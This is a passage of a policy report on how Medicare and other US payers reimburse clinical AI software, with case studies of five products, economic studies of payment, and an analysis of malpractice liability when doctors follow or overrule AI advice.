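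Software causes a further problem because hospitals often buy it by subscription, so the cost per patient depends on how many patients they use it on. A hospital that pays $200,000 a year spends $200 per patient if it runs the program on 1,000 inpatients, but $50 if it runs it on 4,000. The most Medicare would add for each patient, at 65% of that cost, falls from $130 to $32.50. CMS asked for advice on how to calculate a cost per case, and whether to update the figure each year with the latest subscriber data, according to the *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary*. The agency acknowledged that subscription-based and AI-driven products may differ from a discrete item used during a hospital stay. One applicant for fiscal 2027 was Aidoc, a maker of imaging AI, with a program that triages CT scans of the body.

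### Software as a Medical Service

On July 2, 2026, CMS proposed giving clinical software its own payment category in hospital outpatient departments. The rule would apply to about 3,500 hospitals, according to CMS's *Calendar Year 2027 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS)* (2026). The agency also proposed renaming the category from "software as a service" to "Software as a Medical Service" (SaMS). The category would cover software that supports clinical decisions through algorithmic analysis, but not remote patient monitoring or prescription digital therapeutics.

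CMS would designate 36 codes as SaMS, including retinal image analysis, brain MRI measurement, electrocardiogram software like the heart program, and the coronary test that dominates the claims data. It would move 21 of them from ordinary clinical groups into new-technology groups, at rates close to those for 2026. Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a Medicare policy blog, called this a "holding pen" because CMS had concluded that the ordinary groups didn't suit software but did not yet have a permanent replacement.

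Under a new status indicator, O1, contractors would pay for the software separately and in full, even if the patient had other procedures that day. CMS would also use O1 to track SaMS claims, according to Reed Smith's *CMS proposes an interim payment policy for software as a medical service*. CMS asked whether it should instead use something closer to its "T" indicator, which halves the payment for all but the most expensive procedure. With that reduction, if the patient in the example above also had a costlier procedure, Medicare would pay $475 instead of $950, and the hospital would lose $425 even though its claim was approved.

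The proposal also covered algorithms that reanalyse existing laboratory data, such as AI that reviews digital pathology slides. Medicare pays for these as laboratory tests, and only if a certified laboratory performs them. CMS reasoned that once the original test is done, running an algorithm on the results doesn't require a laboratory. It proposed moving ten codes into the outpatient system. In doctors' offices, the regional contractors would set the price, so a company could go from one national rate to several local ones.

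In the proposed physician fee schedule, which followed on July 14, CMS did much less. It adopted the new name and asked for comments on whether Medicare should pay for software consistently across settings, but left the relative value units unchanged. WSGR also points out that most of the 36 codes already existed and that Medicare was already paying for them. The new category would not help a tool that has no code.

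CMS issued the final outpatient rule on November 3, 2026. Muoio (2026) reported in *CMS' final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B* that the rule moderated the changes hospitals had opposed most but kept them largely intact. CMS announced the final physician rule the next day and said it had removed outdated steps from the formula for doctors' rates. Bettelheim (2026) reported in *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* that Medicare had recognised software as a medical service for payment purposes in one of its November rules, but that officials were still struggling to value some AI services and were asking companies for advice. The report doesn't give the details, so the 36 codes, the 21 transfers and the O1 indicator are still best treated as parts of the July proposal.

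### A bill and a roadmap

Device makers want Congress to decide how Medicare pays for AI software. The Health Tech Investment Act would require CMS to place "algorithm-based healthcare services" in new-technology groups, using cost data from the manufacturer, and keep them there for at least five years. It would apply only to services that use a device cleared or approved by the FDA, which leaves out some decision-support software that the law doesn't treat as a device. Senators introduced their version in April 2025, and a House version followed. Neither had left committee by July 23, 2026, when WSGR advised companies not to build their plans around the bill.

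Paying a fixed rate for five years would remove much of the uncertainty that device makers complain about, but it would also fix the price of a product whose costs tend to fall. If the cost of an analysis dropped from $900 to $300 in the second year, Medicare would keep paying $950 for the rest of the five years, and the vendor and the hospital would share the difference. The bill also relies on the manufacturer's own cost data, which adds to the risk of overpayment because a company would have an incentive to report high costs at the start.

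In November 2026, by contrast, CMS under the Trump administration published an eight-page roadmap for AI in health care, which Bettelheim counts among the most concrete steps so far towards covering AI as a form of care. CMS proposes paying for outcomes when AI helps with chronic disease, prevention, screening or lifestyle coaching. It would judge safety and effectiveness by a "better than today" standard, comparing an AI system with the care patients now receive, including the delays and errors in that care. CMS would start with lower-risk uses and allow more autonomy as evidence accumulated. It also wants to test new payment arrangements with states in Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and to replace differing state rules with national standards.

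The roadmap is a statement of intent, and no clinic can bill under it. However, Medicare already pays for outcomes on a limited scale.

### ACCESS

CMS launched its ACCESS model in July 2026 and plans to run it for ten years. More than 150 organisations take part, according to *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), a report from the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products. They look after patients with long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, joint and muscle problems or depression. Medicare pays half the money up front and withholds the rest until the organisation shows results. ACCESS doesn't require AI or specify whether a nurse, a doctor or a program should do the work.

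As an invented example, suppose the full payment is $300 per patient per year, and a company earns 60% of the withheld half. It receives $150 plus $90, or $240. If it spends $260 per patient on nurses' time, it loses $20, but if it gets the same results with software for $100, it makes $140. PHTI says the real rates are also low enough to push participants towards automation. These payments aren't calculated from the relative value units that leave autonomous software with $16.32.

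ACCESS shuts out many existing clinics because participants can't receive any other Medicare payment for the patients they enrol. A practice that also sees those patients for other problems would lose the Medicare payments for that care. PHTI expects ACCESS to speed up adoption mainly among new companies outside the traditional system. The market for those companies may grow, since health plans that insure 165 million Americans have pledged to adopt a similar structure by 2028.

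According to Bettelheim, the administration wants to extend ACCESS to primary care. PHTI's report gives a reason to doubt that this will be easy. Blood pressure is simple to measure and responds fairly directly to changes in medication. But a primary-care patient may have five conditions and see four clinicians, which makes it hard to tell who or what deserves the credit when that patient stays out of hospital. By December 2026, ACCESS had been running for only five months, too short a time to show whether it saves money or improves health.

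### The dispute over paying per use

Developers argue that unpredictable payment keeps effective tools from being used. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, responded to the rule for 2025 in *Final CMS Hospital Outpatient Payment Rule Contains Significant Improvement for Patient Access*, calling for a formal payment pathway for algorithm-based services in outpatient departments. The July 2026 proposal would partly grant this request. Hospitals say that Medicare's policies are too narrow for the range of AI equipment on the market, and the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington research group, found that health systems put AI for administrative tasks first because it pays off more reliably, as Bettelheim reports.

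Medicare's recent handling of remote patient monitoring supports the complaint about unpredictability. CMS had planned to end payments for monitoring by third-party companies, but after an outcry from the virtual-care industry it postponed the change until 2029 (Vaidya, 2026, *CMS postpones RPM payment halt for 2 years*). Monitoring isn't part of SaMS, but an investor in clinical software could reasonably wonder whether payments for that software will be any more secure. An investor at PHTI's workshop said that "capital flees uncertainty" and praised the ten-year term of ACCESS for that reason.

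The developers have a weaker case that their tools work. AdvaMed asked for payment for devices that the FDA had cleared or approved, but most of these have no trial showing that they improve patient outcomes, so a payment pathway open to every cleared device would help many unproven tools along with some proven ones.

PHTI objects to payment per use, even for good tools. Its report draws on a May 2026 workshop with people from health systems, insurers, technology companies, investment firms, universities and federal agencies. They used high blood pressure as their main example because it has effective treatments, well-tested measures of success and a plausible route to autonomous care. Yet fewer than one in four American adults with high blood pressure have it under control. The participants concluded that AI would increase spending under fee-for-service. Suppose a doctor reviews 20 patients'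 readings a day at $50 each, for a total of $1,000. If a program drafts the recommendations and the doctor can review 60, the bill for a day's work rises to $3,000 unless Medicare cuts the fee. An autonomous program wouldn't be limited by the doctor's time. Each additional run costs almost nothing, so a company paid per use would have a strong incentive to run the program as often as the rules allow.

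Few of the workshop's participants would have been satisfied with the existing alternatives either. Capitation can reward a clinic for using AI that saves money, but only on the patients it covers, and most clinics deal with several insurers on different terms. If a clinic spends $100,000 on a program that cuts the cost of its patients' care by $300,000, and only 30% of that saving comes from patients under capitation, it keeps $90,000 and loses $10,000 on the purchase. The clinic also has to retrain staff and redesign its work before it sees any return, and it may struggle to show which of its programs produced the saving. PHTI reaches a similar conclusion about contracts that add bonuses for quality.

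PHTI cites a survey of 276 organisations with contracts that let them share in savings. Only a third had adopted digital technology for opioid addiction, and they used it alongside traditional care. This suggests that a financial incentive may not be enough, but a survey about addiction treatment published in 2023 shows little about current AI. The warning about rising costs is also a prediction. Medicare paid radiologists $8 million for AI services over six years, too little to have had much effect on its budget.

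PHTI proposes that Medicare set rates high enough at first to attract early users, then lower them as use grows and costs fall. Medicare would also withhold part of the payment until results are available. This approach is nearly the opposite of the five-year guarantee in the Health Tech Investment Act. PHTI concedes that low rates could lead clinics to avoid the technology or offer it only to patients for whom it is profitable.

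The risk of paying per use probably depends on the tool. A coronary analysis requires a CT scan, and a patient with chest pain is unlikely to need several in a year, so the number of eligible patients limits the bill. A program that adjusts blood-pressure medication has no such limit, because it can review a patient's readings every day. A fee for each analysis, with a clear coverage policy, could work tolerably well for the coronary test, but Medicare would have to pay for the blood-pressure program by the month or by the result.

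## Five technologies and what payment did for them

Five medical software products have payment histories detailed enough to compare: computer-aided detection for mammograms, Heartflow's coronary test, the eye-screening program IDx-DR, stroke software from Viz.ai, and treatment apps from Pear Therapeutics. Pear's apps delivered set lessons and exercises and contained little that anyone would now call AI, but Pear faced the same regulator and insurers as AI makers. The test for each product is whether it had good evidence, a willing user and a rule that hindered its use.

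### Mammography software

Computer-aided detection marks spots on a mammogram that may be cancer, and a radiologist decides what to do about them. The FDA approved the first product in 1998, and Medicare began paying for its use in 2001. Radiologists had little to lose because the software left them to interpret the image, which is the part they bill for (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026, *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*).

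Radiologists used computer-aided detection on 3.6% of screening mammograms among older women on Medicare in 2001 and 60.5% in 2006. Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues reported these figures in *Short-Term Outcomes of Screening Mammography Using Computer-Aided Detection* (2013).

By then there was reason to doubt that the software helped. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton and colleagues, 2007) had examined about 429,000 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which started using the software during the study. At those seven, the share of women without cancer who correctly got a clear result fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, so 30 more in every 1,000 were called back for further tests. Biopsies rose by almost 20%, while the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms barely changed.

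*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (2015), by Constance Lehman of Massachusetts General Hospital and colleagues, covered 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without the software. Those who worked both ways missed more cancers when they used it. The study addressed two possible objections to the earlier result, that it came from film mammograms and that radiologists were still learning to use the software. Neither study was randomised, so the women or the clinics may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, but a large benefit would probably have shown up in at least one of them.

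Medicare's payment probably accounts for much of the software's spread, since few clinics used it in the three years between approval and payment. But clinics were also replacing film with digital machines in those years, which meant they no longer had to scan every image before the software could read it. By 2018 Medicare had stopped paying separately for the software and included it in the rate for the mammogram. Newer AI for mammography has been tested in much better trials, but no insurer in 2001 could have known it was coming.

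### Heartflow's coronary test

Heartflow makes the coronary test that dominates the claims data. The FDA cleared it in 2014, according to Medical Device Network. Doctors use the test's estimate of blood flow to decide which patients need an invasive angiogram, in which they thread a catheter into the arteries of the heart.

*Fractional flow reserve derived from computed tomography coronary angiography* (Curzen, Nicholas and colleagues, 2021) reports the FORECAST trial, which randomly assigned 1,400 British patients with stable chest pain to usual care or to a CT scan, with Heartflow's analysis added if the scan showed a sufficiently narrowed artery. Over nine months, 19% of the Heartflow group had an invasive angiogram, compared with 25% of the usual-care group. The angiogram found no major artery blocked in 30 patients in the Heartflow group and 62 in the usual-care group. But the Heartflow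 group's care cost slightly more on average, £1,605 against £1,491, a difference that could be due to chance. About one patient in ten in each group died, had a heart attack or stroke, or was hospitalised with heart trouble.

So the test spares some patients an unpleasant procedure that carries a small risk, but there is no sign that it prevents heart attacks. It didn't save money either, although the British body that advises the health service on value had recommended it in 2017 because it expected large savings. Heartflow's *Late Breaking Data from Independent Government-Funded Trial at ESC* (2026) reports similar findings from FUSION, a newer government-funded trial, including a reduction of nearly half in unnecessary invasive procedures.

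Medicare began paying hospitals $1,450.50 per analysis in January 2018, as MassDevice reported. Hospitals billed for the test under four temporary codes until January 2024, when a permanent code replaced them and Medicare raised the hospital rate by about 7%, according to Heartflow (2024). Cardiovascular Business' *'A huge win'* gives the new rate as $997, rising to $1,017 in 2025. These figures imply a 2023 rate of about $930, more than a third below the 2018 rate.

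Doctors ordered more of the tests while the price fell. The company had analysed scans for more than 250,000 patients worldwide by the time it got its permanent code. A temporary code evidently doesn't prevent growth if Medicare attaches a workable rate to it, as it did here with $930.

It is harder to see what the permanent code added. The 2023 and 2024 revenue figures below come from Fierce Biotech's *Coronary AI diagnostic developer Heartflow files $100M IPO*, the 2025 figure from Heartflow (2026), and the 2026 forecast from Wallace (2026), *What Heartflow (HTFL) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*.

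| Year | Revenue | Growth | What changed in January |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $87.2m | – | Nothing; last year of temporary codes |
| 2024 | $125.8m | 44% | Permanent code for the blood-flow test |
| 2025 | $176.0m | 40% | Medicare doubled its hospital rate for the underlying CT scan |
| 2026 (forecast) | $262m–$264m | 49–50% | Permanent code for plaque analysis |

Growth of 44% is fast but not obviously faster than before. Among the commercially insured patients Zhang and colleagues studied, paid uses of AI software grew by an average of 83% a year between 2018 and 2023, though from almost nothing. This test accounted for three-quarters of those uses.

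Other factors also contributed to Heartflow's growth. Cardiovascular Business' *Heartflow reports significant revenue growth as CCTA sees wider adoption* links the company's success to the 2021 chest-pain guidelines of the main American cardiology societies, which included the test. Medicare's hospital rate for the coronary CT scans that Heartflow analyses also rose, from $175.06 in 2024 to $357.13 in 2025, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Action Steps Following CCTA Coding Change From 2025 OPPS Final Rule* (2025). This gave hospitals that had been losing money on the scans a new reason to do them, and more scans mean more business for Heartflow even if the payment for its software stays the same.

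The company's newer product, which measures fatty plaque in the artery walls, offers a slightly cleaner comparison. Medicare set a rate of $950 for such software for 2025, and five of its seven regional contractors had adopted coverage policies for it. At the end of 2025, 489 American hospitals and clinics had the product. It got a permanent code in January 2026. The American College of Cardiology's *Highlights From the 2026 Hospital OPPS Final Rule* (2025) lists the code at $950.50, so Medicare's price hardly changed. Private insurers were extending coverage over the same period. Heartflow put the share of insured Americans with coverage at about 75% at the end of 2025 and 82% by the autumn of 2026, and it expects about 1,300 sites to have the product by the end of 2026.

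The near-tripling in a year, while the Medicare rate stayed flat, suggests that the permanent code and private coverage made a difference. But new evidence also became available, which can help a company sell more. Wallace reports that in a registry of more than 6,000 patients, those whose doctors used the plaque analysis had 34% fewer major cardiovascular events within a year than similar patients who had only the scan. The researchers matched patients on their recorded characteristics instead of assigning them at random, so some of the difference may have arisen because doctors who order more tests also treat more aggressively. The result can still help sales even if the analysis didn't cause the whole difference.

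By the third quarter of 2026 Heartflow was billing for 98,155 analyses, up 89.5% in a year, but it was still losing money. Its accumulated losses had reached almost $1.1 billion by the end of 2025, and it expects to generate cash only by mid-2028, fourteen years after clearance and ten after Medicare began paying hospitals for the test. New customers take about a year to reach near-full use of the blood-flow test. Even a product with a good payment rate, a place in the guidelines and a large sales force takes years to spread, and it needs investors who can wait that long.

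### IDx-DR and the limits of a billing code

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices anything, and treatment works best if it starts early. Guidelines therefore recommend an eye examination every year. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* cites a study in which only 50–60% of Medicare patients with diabetes had one. The figure was 30–40% in smaller health systems and among poorer city patients.

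IDx-DR, which its maker Digital Diagnostics now sells as LumineticsCore, moves the examination to the family doctor's office. A staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the program reports within minutes whether the patient needs a specialist, without a doctor reviewing the photographs.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the program at ten primary-care sites, where existing staff took the pictures after four hours of training. Of the 900 people enrolled, 819 had fully analysable results. The program caught 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, both above the thresholds the company had discussed with the FDA. Under the harshest assumption about 40 patients with no reference grading, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still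 above the 33% to 73% that ophthalmologists looking into the eye achieved by the same standard in earlier studies the paper cites. Several of the researchers had ties to the company, but an independent reading centre graded the reference images.

The FDA authorised the program in April 2018, the first time it had allowed an AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician. Evidence that the program changes what happens to patients came later. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to an AI examination during their clinic visit or to the usual referral. Everyone in the AI group was examined, compared with 22% of the referral group. The design nearly guaranteed that gap, because only the AI group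 had the camera in the room. The follow-up figures are more informative. Of those with an abnormal AI result, 64% went on to see an eye specialist, compared with 22% of the whole referral group. The best trial of the program's effect on care is therefore in patients younger than 22, the minimum age in the FDA's authorisation.

There was no billing code for autonomous reading until January 2021, almost three years after authorisation. If that had been the main obstacle, use should have climbed once it was gone. Researchers at Stanford looked for such a rise in the records of 62 American healthcare organisations with nearly five million diabetic patients. Hutton (2024), in *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy*, reports what they found: 58 uses per 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 in 2023. In total, 3,440 patients had an AI examination, which Hutton gives as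 0.09% of those with diabetes. (Divided by all five million, it is 0.07%.)

Over the same two years, use of remote imaging read by people rose by 185%. Clinics were willing to photograph eyes and send the pictures elsewhere, so neither the camera nor screening outside an eye clinic can explain why AI use stayed flat.

The Stanford team's records are incomplete. More than 80% of the AI patients were in the South, so a few organisations probably supplied most of them, and one clinic group dropping the program could cancel out growth at several others. Wu and colleagues found over 15,000 claims for retinal AI in commercial insurance data by mid-2023, so the Stanford records missed much of the activity. Even so, neither source suggests that the new code led to a surge in use.

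Money may still be part of the explanation, because the rate attached to a billing code can be too low to cover a clinic's costs. Medicare's first national rate for retinal AI was about $45. Suppose a clinic pays the vendor $25 per examination and $12,000 for a camera. It keeps $20 per examination, so it needs 600 examinations to recover the price of the camera, before paying anyone to operate it. If it has 400 diabetic patients and half already see an eye doctor, examining the other 200 once a year would take three years. A large clinic could do it in one. The prices other than Medicare's are invented, but they show how a small practice could turn down a program that is accurate, authorised and billable.

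Some clinics are still enthusiastic. The director of clinic operations at Tarzana Treatment Centers, an early adopter, told KFF Health News that the technology was "a godsend". One patient there used to take a bus to a specialist and wait a week for the result. By 2026 the FDA had authorised three such systems, according to Retinal Physician. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that IDx-DR is in more than 1,000 clinics, citing the manufacturer. Like the hospital surveys, that figure doesn't show how many patients the software reaches.

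### Viz.ai and a payment that ran out

Viz.ai's first product looks for a clot blocking one of the large arteries of the brain. Doctors can often pull the clot out through a catheter, but brain tissue dies while they arrange the procedure. The software analyses the CT scan as soon as the hospital takes it and alerts the stroke specialist by phone if it detects a possible clot. The FDA authorised it in February 2018.

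In October 2020, Viz.ai's stroke software became the first AI software to earn an add-on payment from Medicare, worth up to $1,040 per patient. Medicare limits these payments to 65% of a technology's cost, which implies a cost of about $1,600 per patient. Add-on payments are temporary, and this one had to end by the autumn of 2023. In theory, Medicare's standard payment for a stroke patient then rises to cover the cost. Cybil Roehrenbeck, a lawyer who runs a trade group for medical AI companies, argues in TechTarget's *Innovation interrupted* that nobody can check whether it does.

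The best trial was published near the end of that period. In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (2023), Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues switched the software on at four stroke centres in the Houston area in random order and compared 243 patients treated before and after. With the software, the time from arrival to the start of the procedure was 11 minutes shorter. Faster removal of a clot leaves patients less disabled on average, so 11 minutes is useful, but the trial was too small to show a difference in recovery. Three years earlier, Medicare had agreed on thinner evidence that the product was a substantial clinical improvement.

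There is no sign that hospitals dropped the software after the $1,040 payment ended, which suggests that they hadn't bought it for the money. By 2024 the company reported more than 1,600 hospitals on its platform, more than it had claimed while the payment lasted. The figure is the company's own, and the platform had by then expanded to other conditions, so it doesn't measure how many stroke patients the software reached.

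Hospitals also had reason to keep the software because clot removal is well paid, and a stroke centre that hears about patients sooner can accept more transfers from smaller hospitals. Suppose a centre pays $50,000 a year for the software and makes $10,000 on each extra patient. Five more patients a year would cover the cost, even if Medicare paid nothing towards it. The add-on payment may have mattered most at the start, when the company had to persuade cautious finance departments to try something new. A program that read the same scans but brought in no extra patients, or that saved money for somebody else, wouldn't have given hospitals this extra income.

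### Pear Therapeutics

Pear sold apps that doctors prescribed like drugs. The first, reSET, treated addiction to alcohol, cocaine, cannabis and stimulants. It grew out of an online programme that Campbell and colleagues tested on 507 patients at ten clinics (*Internet-Delivered Treatment for Substance Abuse*, 2014). Patients received either ordinary counselling or the programme in place of some of it. In the FDA's analysis of the 399 patients whose main problem wasn't opioids, 40.3% of those with the programme stayed abstinent through the last four weeks of treatment, compared with 17.6% of those without it.

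That is a large effect for addiction treatment. But patients in the programme could also win prizes for clean urine tests and for finishing lessons. Such prizes work well without any software, so the trial can't show how much the lessons contributed. The FDA authorised reSET in 2017. Two more apps followed, one for opioid addiction in 2018 and one for insomnia in 2020. In its trial, the opioid app kept more patients in treatment but didn't reduce their drug use.

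Medicare couldn't pay for any of them. The law lists the kinds of product and service that Medicare may cover, and the list did not include apps that patients use by themselves at home. Private insurers and state Medicaid programmes could choose to cover them, but most declined.

Doctors wrote about 45,000 prescriptions for Pear's apps in 2022. Patients filled roughly half, and insurers paid for about 41% of those. That leaves around 9,000 paid prescriptions, or one in five. Pear took in $12.7 million that year. It filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, less than two years after investors had valued it at $1.6 billion, and sold its products and patents for about $6 million. Its chief executive blamed insurers for refusing to pay for treatments that worked.

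The numbers support only part of that complaint. If insurers had paid for every filled prescription on the same terms, revenue would have been about $31 million, but Pear was spending more than $100 million a year. It had built a sales force for a market that didn't exist yet, and half the prescriptions went unfilled for reasons unrelated to insurers later refusing claims. Better coverage would have given Pear more time, and perhaps more investment, but the company would also have needed several times as many patients.

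In January 2025, 21 months after the bankruptcy, Medicare introduced three codes for digital mental-health treatment. They apply to devices in a regulatory class that the FDA had created for reSET. A clinician has to supply the app as part of a course of treatment, and Medicare's regional contractors set the price. A company starting now would have these codes to work with, but it would still face local negotiations over price.

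### The cases against the test

| Product | Evidence of benefit | Willing users | Rule in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography software | None found, and more false alarms | Yes | None after 2001 |
| Heartflow's blood-flow test | Fewer needless invasive tests; no fewer heart attacks | Yes | No Medicare hospital rate until 2018 |
| IDx-DR | Accurate; more young patients examined and followed up | Some clinics | No code for autonomous reading until 2021 |
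| Viz.ai's stroke software | Treatment 11 minutes sooner; effect on recovery unknown | Yes | No lasting separate payment, but hospitals bought it |
| Pear's addiction apps | More abstinence with reSET, partly through prizes | Many doctors, about half of patients | No Medicare coverage until 2025 |

IDx-DR before 2021 and reSET before 2025 are the closest examples of institutional friction, though neither is a clean one. Each had a respectable trial, people who wanted to use it and a documented gap in the payment rules. When the gap closed for IDx-DR, use stayed flat in the Stanford team's data, which suggests there were other obstacles. The gap for reSET closed too late for its maker, Pear, to benefit.

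Of the five technologies, mammography software faced the fewest obstacles to adoption and helped patients least. In 2006, a count of the clinics using the latest software would have correctly indicated that mammography had very little institutional friction. Fast adoption should therefore not be treated as a sign that the system is working well.

A separate fee also seems to matter less when the product brings the buyer other income. Viz.ai's customers could earn it from clot removal, but a family doctor who finds eye disease sends the patient to a specialist, who collects the fee for treatment. This may explain more of the difference between the two products than the quality of their evidence does.

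### Studies that isolate payment

Five cases can't establish how much payment matters in general, and these five are a biased selection because they are well known for the dramatic part payment played in them. A product that hospitals adopted easily, or one that failed because doctors found it annoying, rarely becomes a case study in reimbursement. In all five, something else changed at about the same time: digital mammography, a guideline, a new trial, or a company's spending.

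Economists have avoided this problem by studying payment changes that affected some hospitals or regions more than others for reasons unrelated to the technology. Daron Acemoglu and Amy Finkelstein used Medicare's 1983 reform in *Input and Technology Choices in Regulated Industries* (2008). Before the reform, Medicare reimbursed hospitals for its share of whatever they spent. Afterwards, it paid a fixed amount per patient for running costs, such as nurses' wages, but still reimbursed the cost of equipment and buildings. The hospital now paid the full cost of an extra nurse, while Medicare still helped to pay for a new scanner.

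This affected hospitals with many Medicare patients much more than those with few, so Acemoglu and Finkelstein compared the two groups before and after the reform. The hospitals that depended more on Medicare cut labour relative to equipment and adopted more new medical technologies. The reform was meant to restrain spending, but it had this effect because it changed the price of equipment relative to staff. For clinical AI, this suggests looking at what an insurer pays for the work that software could replace, as well as whether the software has a billing code. The finding also lends some support to PHTI's view that ACCESS will push participants towards automation.

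Jeffrey Clemens and Joshua Gottlieb studied fees more directly in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* (2014). In 1997 Medicare merged many of the regions it uses to adjust doctors' fees for local costs. Fees rose in some places and fell in others simply because of where the old boundaries had been. On average, a 2% rise in fees led doctors to provide 3% more care. The effect was largest for elective procedures. Doctors who weren't radiologists also provided more MRI scans, which suggests that higher fees led them to buy or use the machines. Clemens and Gottlieb found little effect on patients' health, though their estimates were imprecise.

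These results are good evidence that payment matters, but they come from hospital equipment in the 1980s and doctors' services around 2000, and a 3% response to a small change in an existing fee is weak evidence of what a new fee would do. A similar study of AI is now possible because Medicare's regional contractors set their own prices for retinal screening in 2021, and at first only five of the seven had coverage policies for plaque analysis. Comparing clinics on either side of the contractors' regional boundaries would show how much of the difference in use came from payment, because the software, FDA decision and trials would be the same on both sides.

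## Who is liable when medical AI is wrong

A hospital that can bill for an AI tool still has to consider who pays if the tool contributes to an injury. In the United States, most lawsuits over medical injuries fall under state law, which judges and legislatures largely developed before medical AI existed. Some doctors expect to take the blame. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said, "Ultimately, it's still going to be the doctor."

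### A missed brain bleed

Suppose a woman goes to an emergency department with a sudden, severe headache. An AI program flags possible bleeding on her CT scan, but the radiologist sees nothing wrong and reports the scan as clear. The hospital sends her home. By the next morning she has permanent brain damage, and a second look at the scan reveals a small bleed.

Her lawyer would probably start with a negligence claim against the radiologist. She has to prove that the radiologist owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and so caused her injury. That standard is what a reasonable radiologist would have done, and even reasonable radiologists miss things. *Deep Learning System Boosts Radiologist Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2022) cites studies that put radiologists' rate of errors and discrepancies at 3–5%. But according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, jurors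 are reluctant to excuse a trained specialist for missing something that they can see for themselves once a lawyer points to it.

If the hospital employs the radiologist, it is liable for the radiologist's negligence. Many American radiologists work for independent groups instead, and the woman may then have to show that the hospital presented the radiologist as one of its own staff. She could also claim that the hospital was careless in choosing, installing or maintaining the software. That claim would be strong if the hospital had skipped an update and the program's alert had never reached the radiologist.

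The developer did nothing wrong here, because its program found the bleed. If the program had missed it too, the woman could try suing under product liability law, which can hold a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The defect can lie in the design, the manufacture or the warnings. But American courts have often treated clinical software as a service that advises a doctor rather than a product. Manufacturers also benefit from the learned-intermediary doctrine, under which they usually have to warn only the doctor, not the patient, about a device's risks.

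Federal law sometimes blocks claims against the developer, which is called preemption. Congress has barred states from imposing safety requirements on medical devices that differ from the FDA's. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court held that this rule protects the maker of a device with premarket approval from most state-law claims that the device is unsafe. In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), it had allowed such claims over a 510(k) device, because 510(k) review focuses on equivalence to an existing device rather than on safety. Most AI devices went through 510(k) review, so most of their makers lack this protection. The Court has not decided whether it covers makers of De Novo devices such as IDx-DR.

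| What happened | Most exposed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The program flagged the bleed and the radiologist overruled it | Radiologist, and the hospital as employer | The radiologist dismissed a correct warning |
| The program and the radiologist both missed it | Radiologist, possibly the developer | The radiologist made the final decision, but the software may have a defect |
| The alert never reached the radiologist | Hospital | It failed to maintain the system |
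| An autonomous program cleared the scan by itself | Developer and hospital | No clinician made the decision |

### Why a doctor might ignore good advice

A doctor can also get into legal trouble by following an AI's recommendation. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) imagined a doctor whose AI system recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. They varied whether the dose is standard, whether it is right for this patient, and whether the doctor follows the recommendation. The patient is harmed in four of the eight combinations.

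In two of the four cases, the patient received the standard dose, and the doctor would probably not be liable because other competent doctors would do the same. In the other two, she received a non-standard dose, and the doctor would probably be liable whether or not the AI had recommended it. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, noted in its summary of the analysis that doctors who want to avoid lawsuits should therefore use AI only to confirm decisions. Patients would then gain little from a system whose advice was better than usual care.

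The strength of this incentive depends on the doctor's expected liability, which is the average cost of claims arising from a decision:

expected liability = chance of injury × chance of a claim if there is an injury × chance of losing the claim × damages

Suppose the standard dose seriously harms 10% of patients like this one, and the AI's dose would harm only 5%. One injured patient in ten brings a claim, and damages are $1 million. The doctor loses 10% of claims after giving the standard dose but 60% after giving the AI's unusual one.

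Rejecting the AI: 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 × $1 million = $1,000

Following the AI: 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.60 × $1 million = $3,000

Following the AI would halve the injuries but triple the doctor's expected liability. These numbers are invented, and the comparison depends heavily on the chance of losing a lawsuit. If that chance were 30% for both doses, following the AI would cost the doctor an expected $1,500 and rejecting it $3,000, so the safer choice for the patient would also carry less liability for the doctor.

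Few negligent injuries become malpractice claims. *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, a set of slides from the nurses' malpractice insurer NSO, lists this as a reason for reassurance, but also warns that an AI system may repeat one error across many patients.

Price and colleagues expected AI eventually to become part of the standard of care, and a doctor who ignored its advice could then risk liability. That shift may take a long time, because courts generally protect doctors who follow a practice that a respectable minority of their peers still accept.

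### How mock jurors judge the doctor

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested the legal analysis on people who might serve on a jury. Each adult in a nationally representative US sample read one of four versions of the chemotherapy story. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision. They analysed 1,356 responses after excluding about a third of participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks, and the results held when everyone was included.

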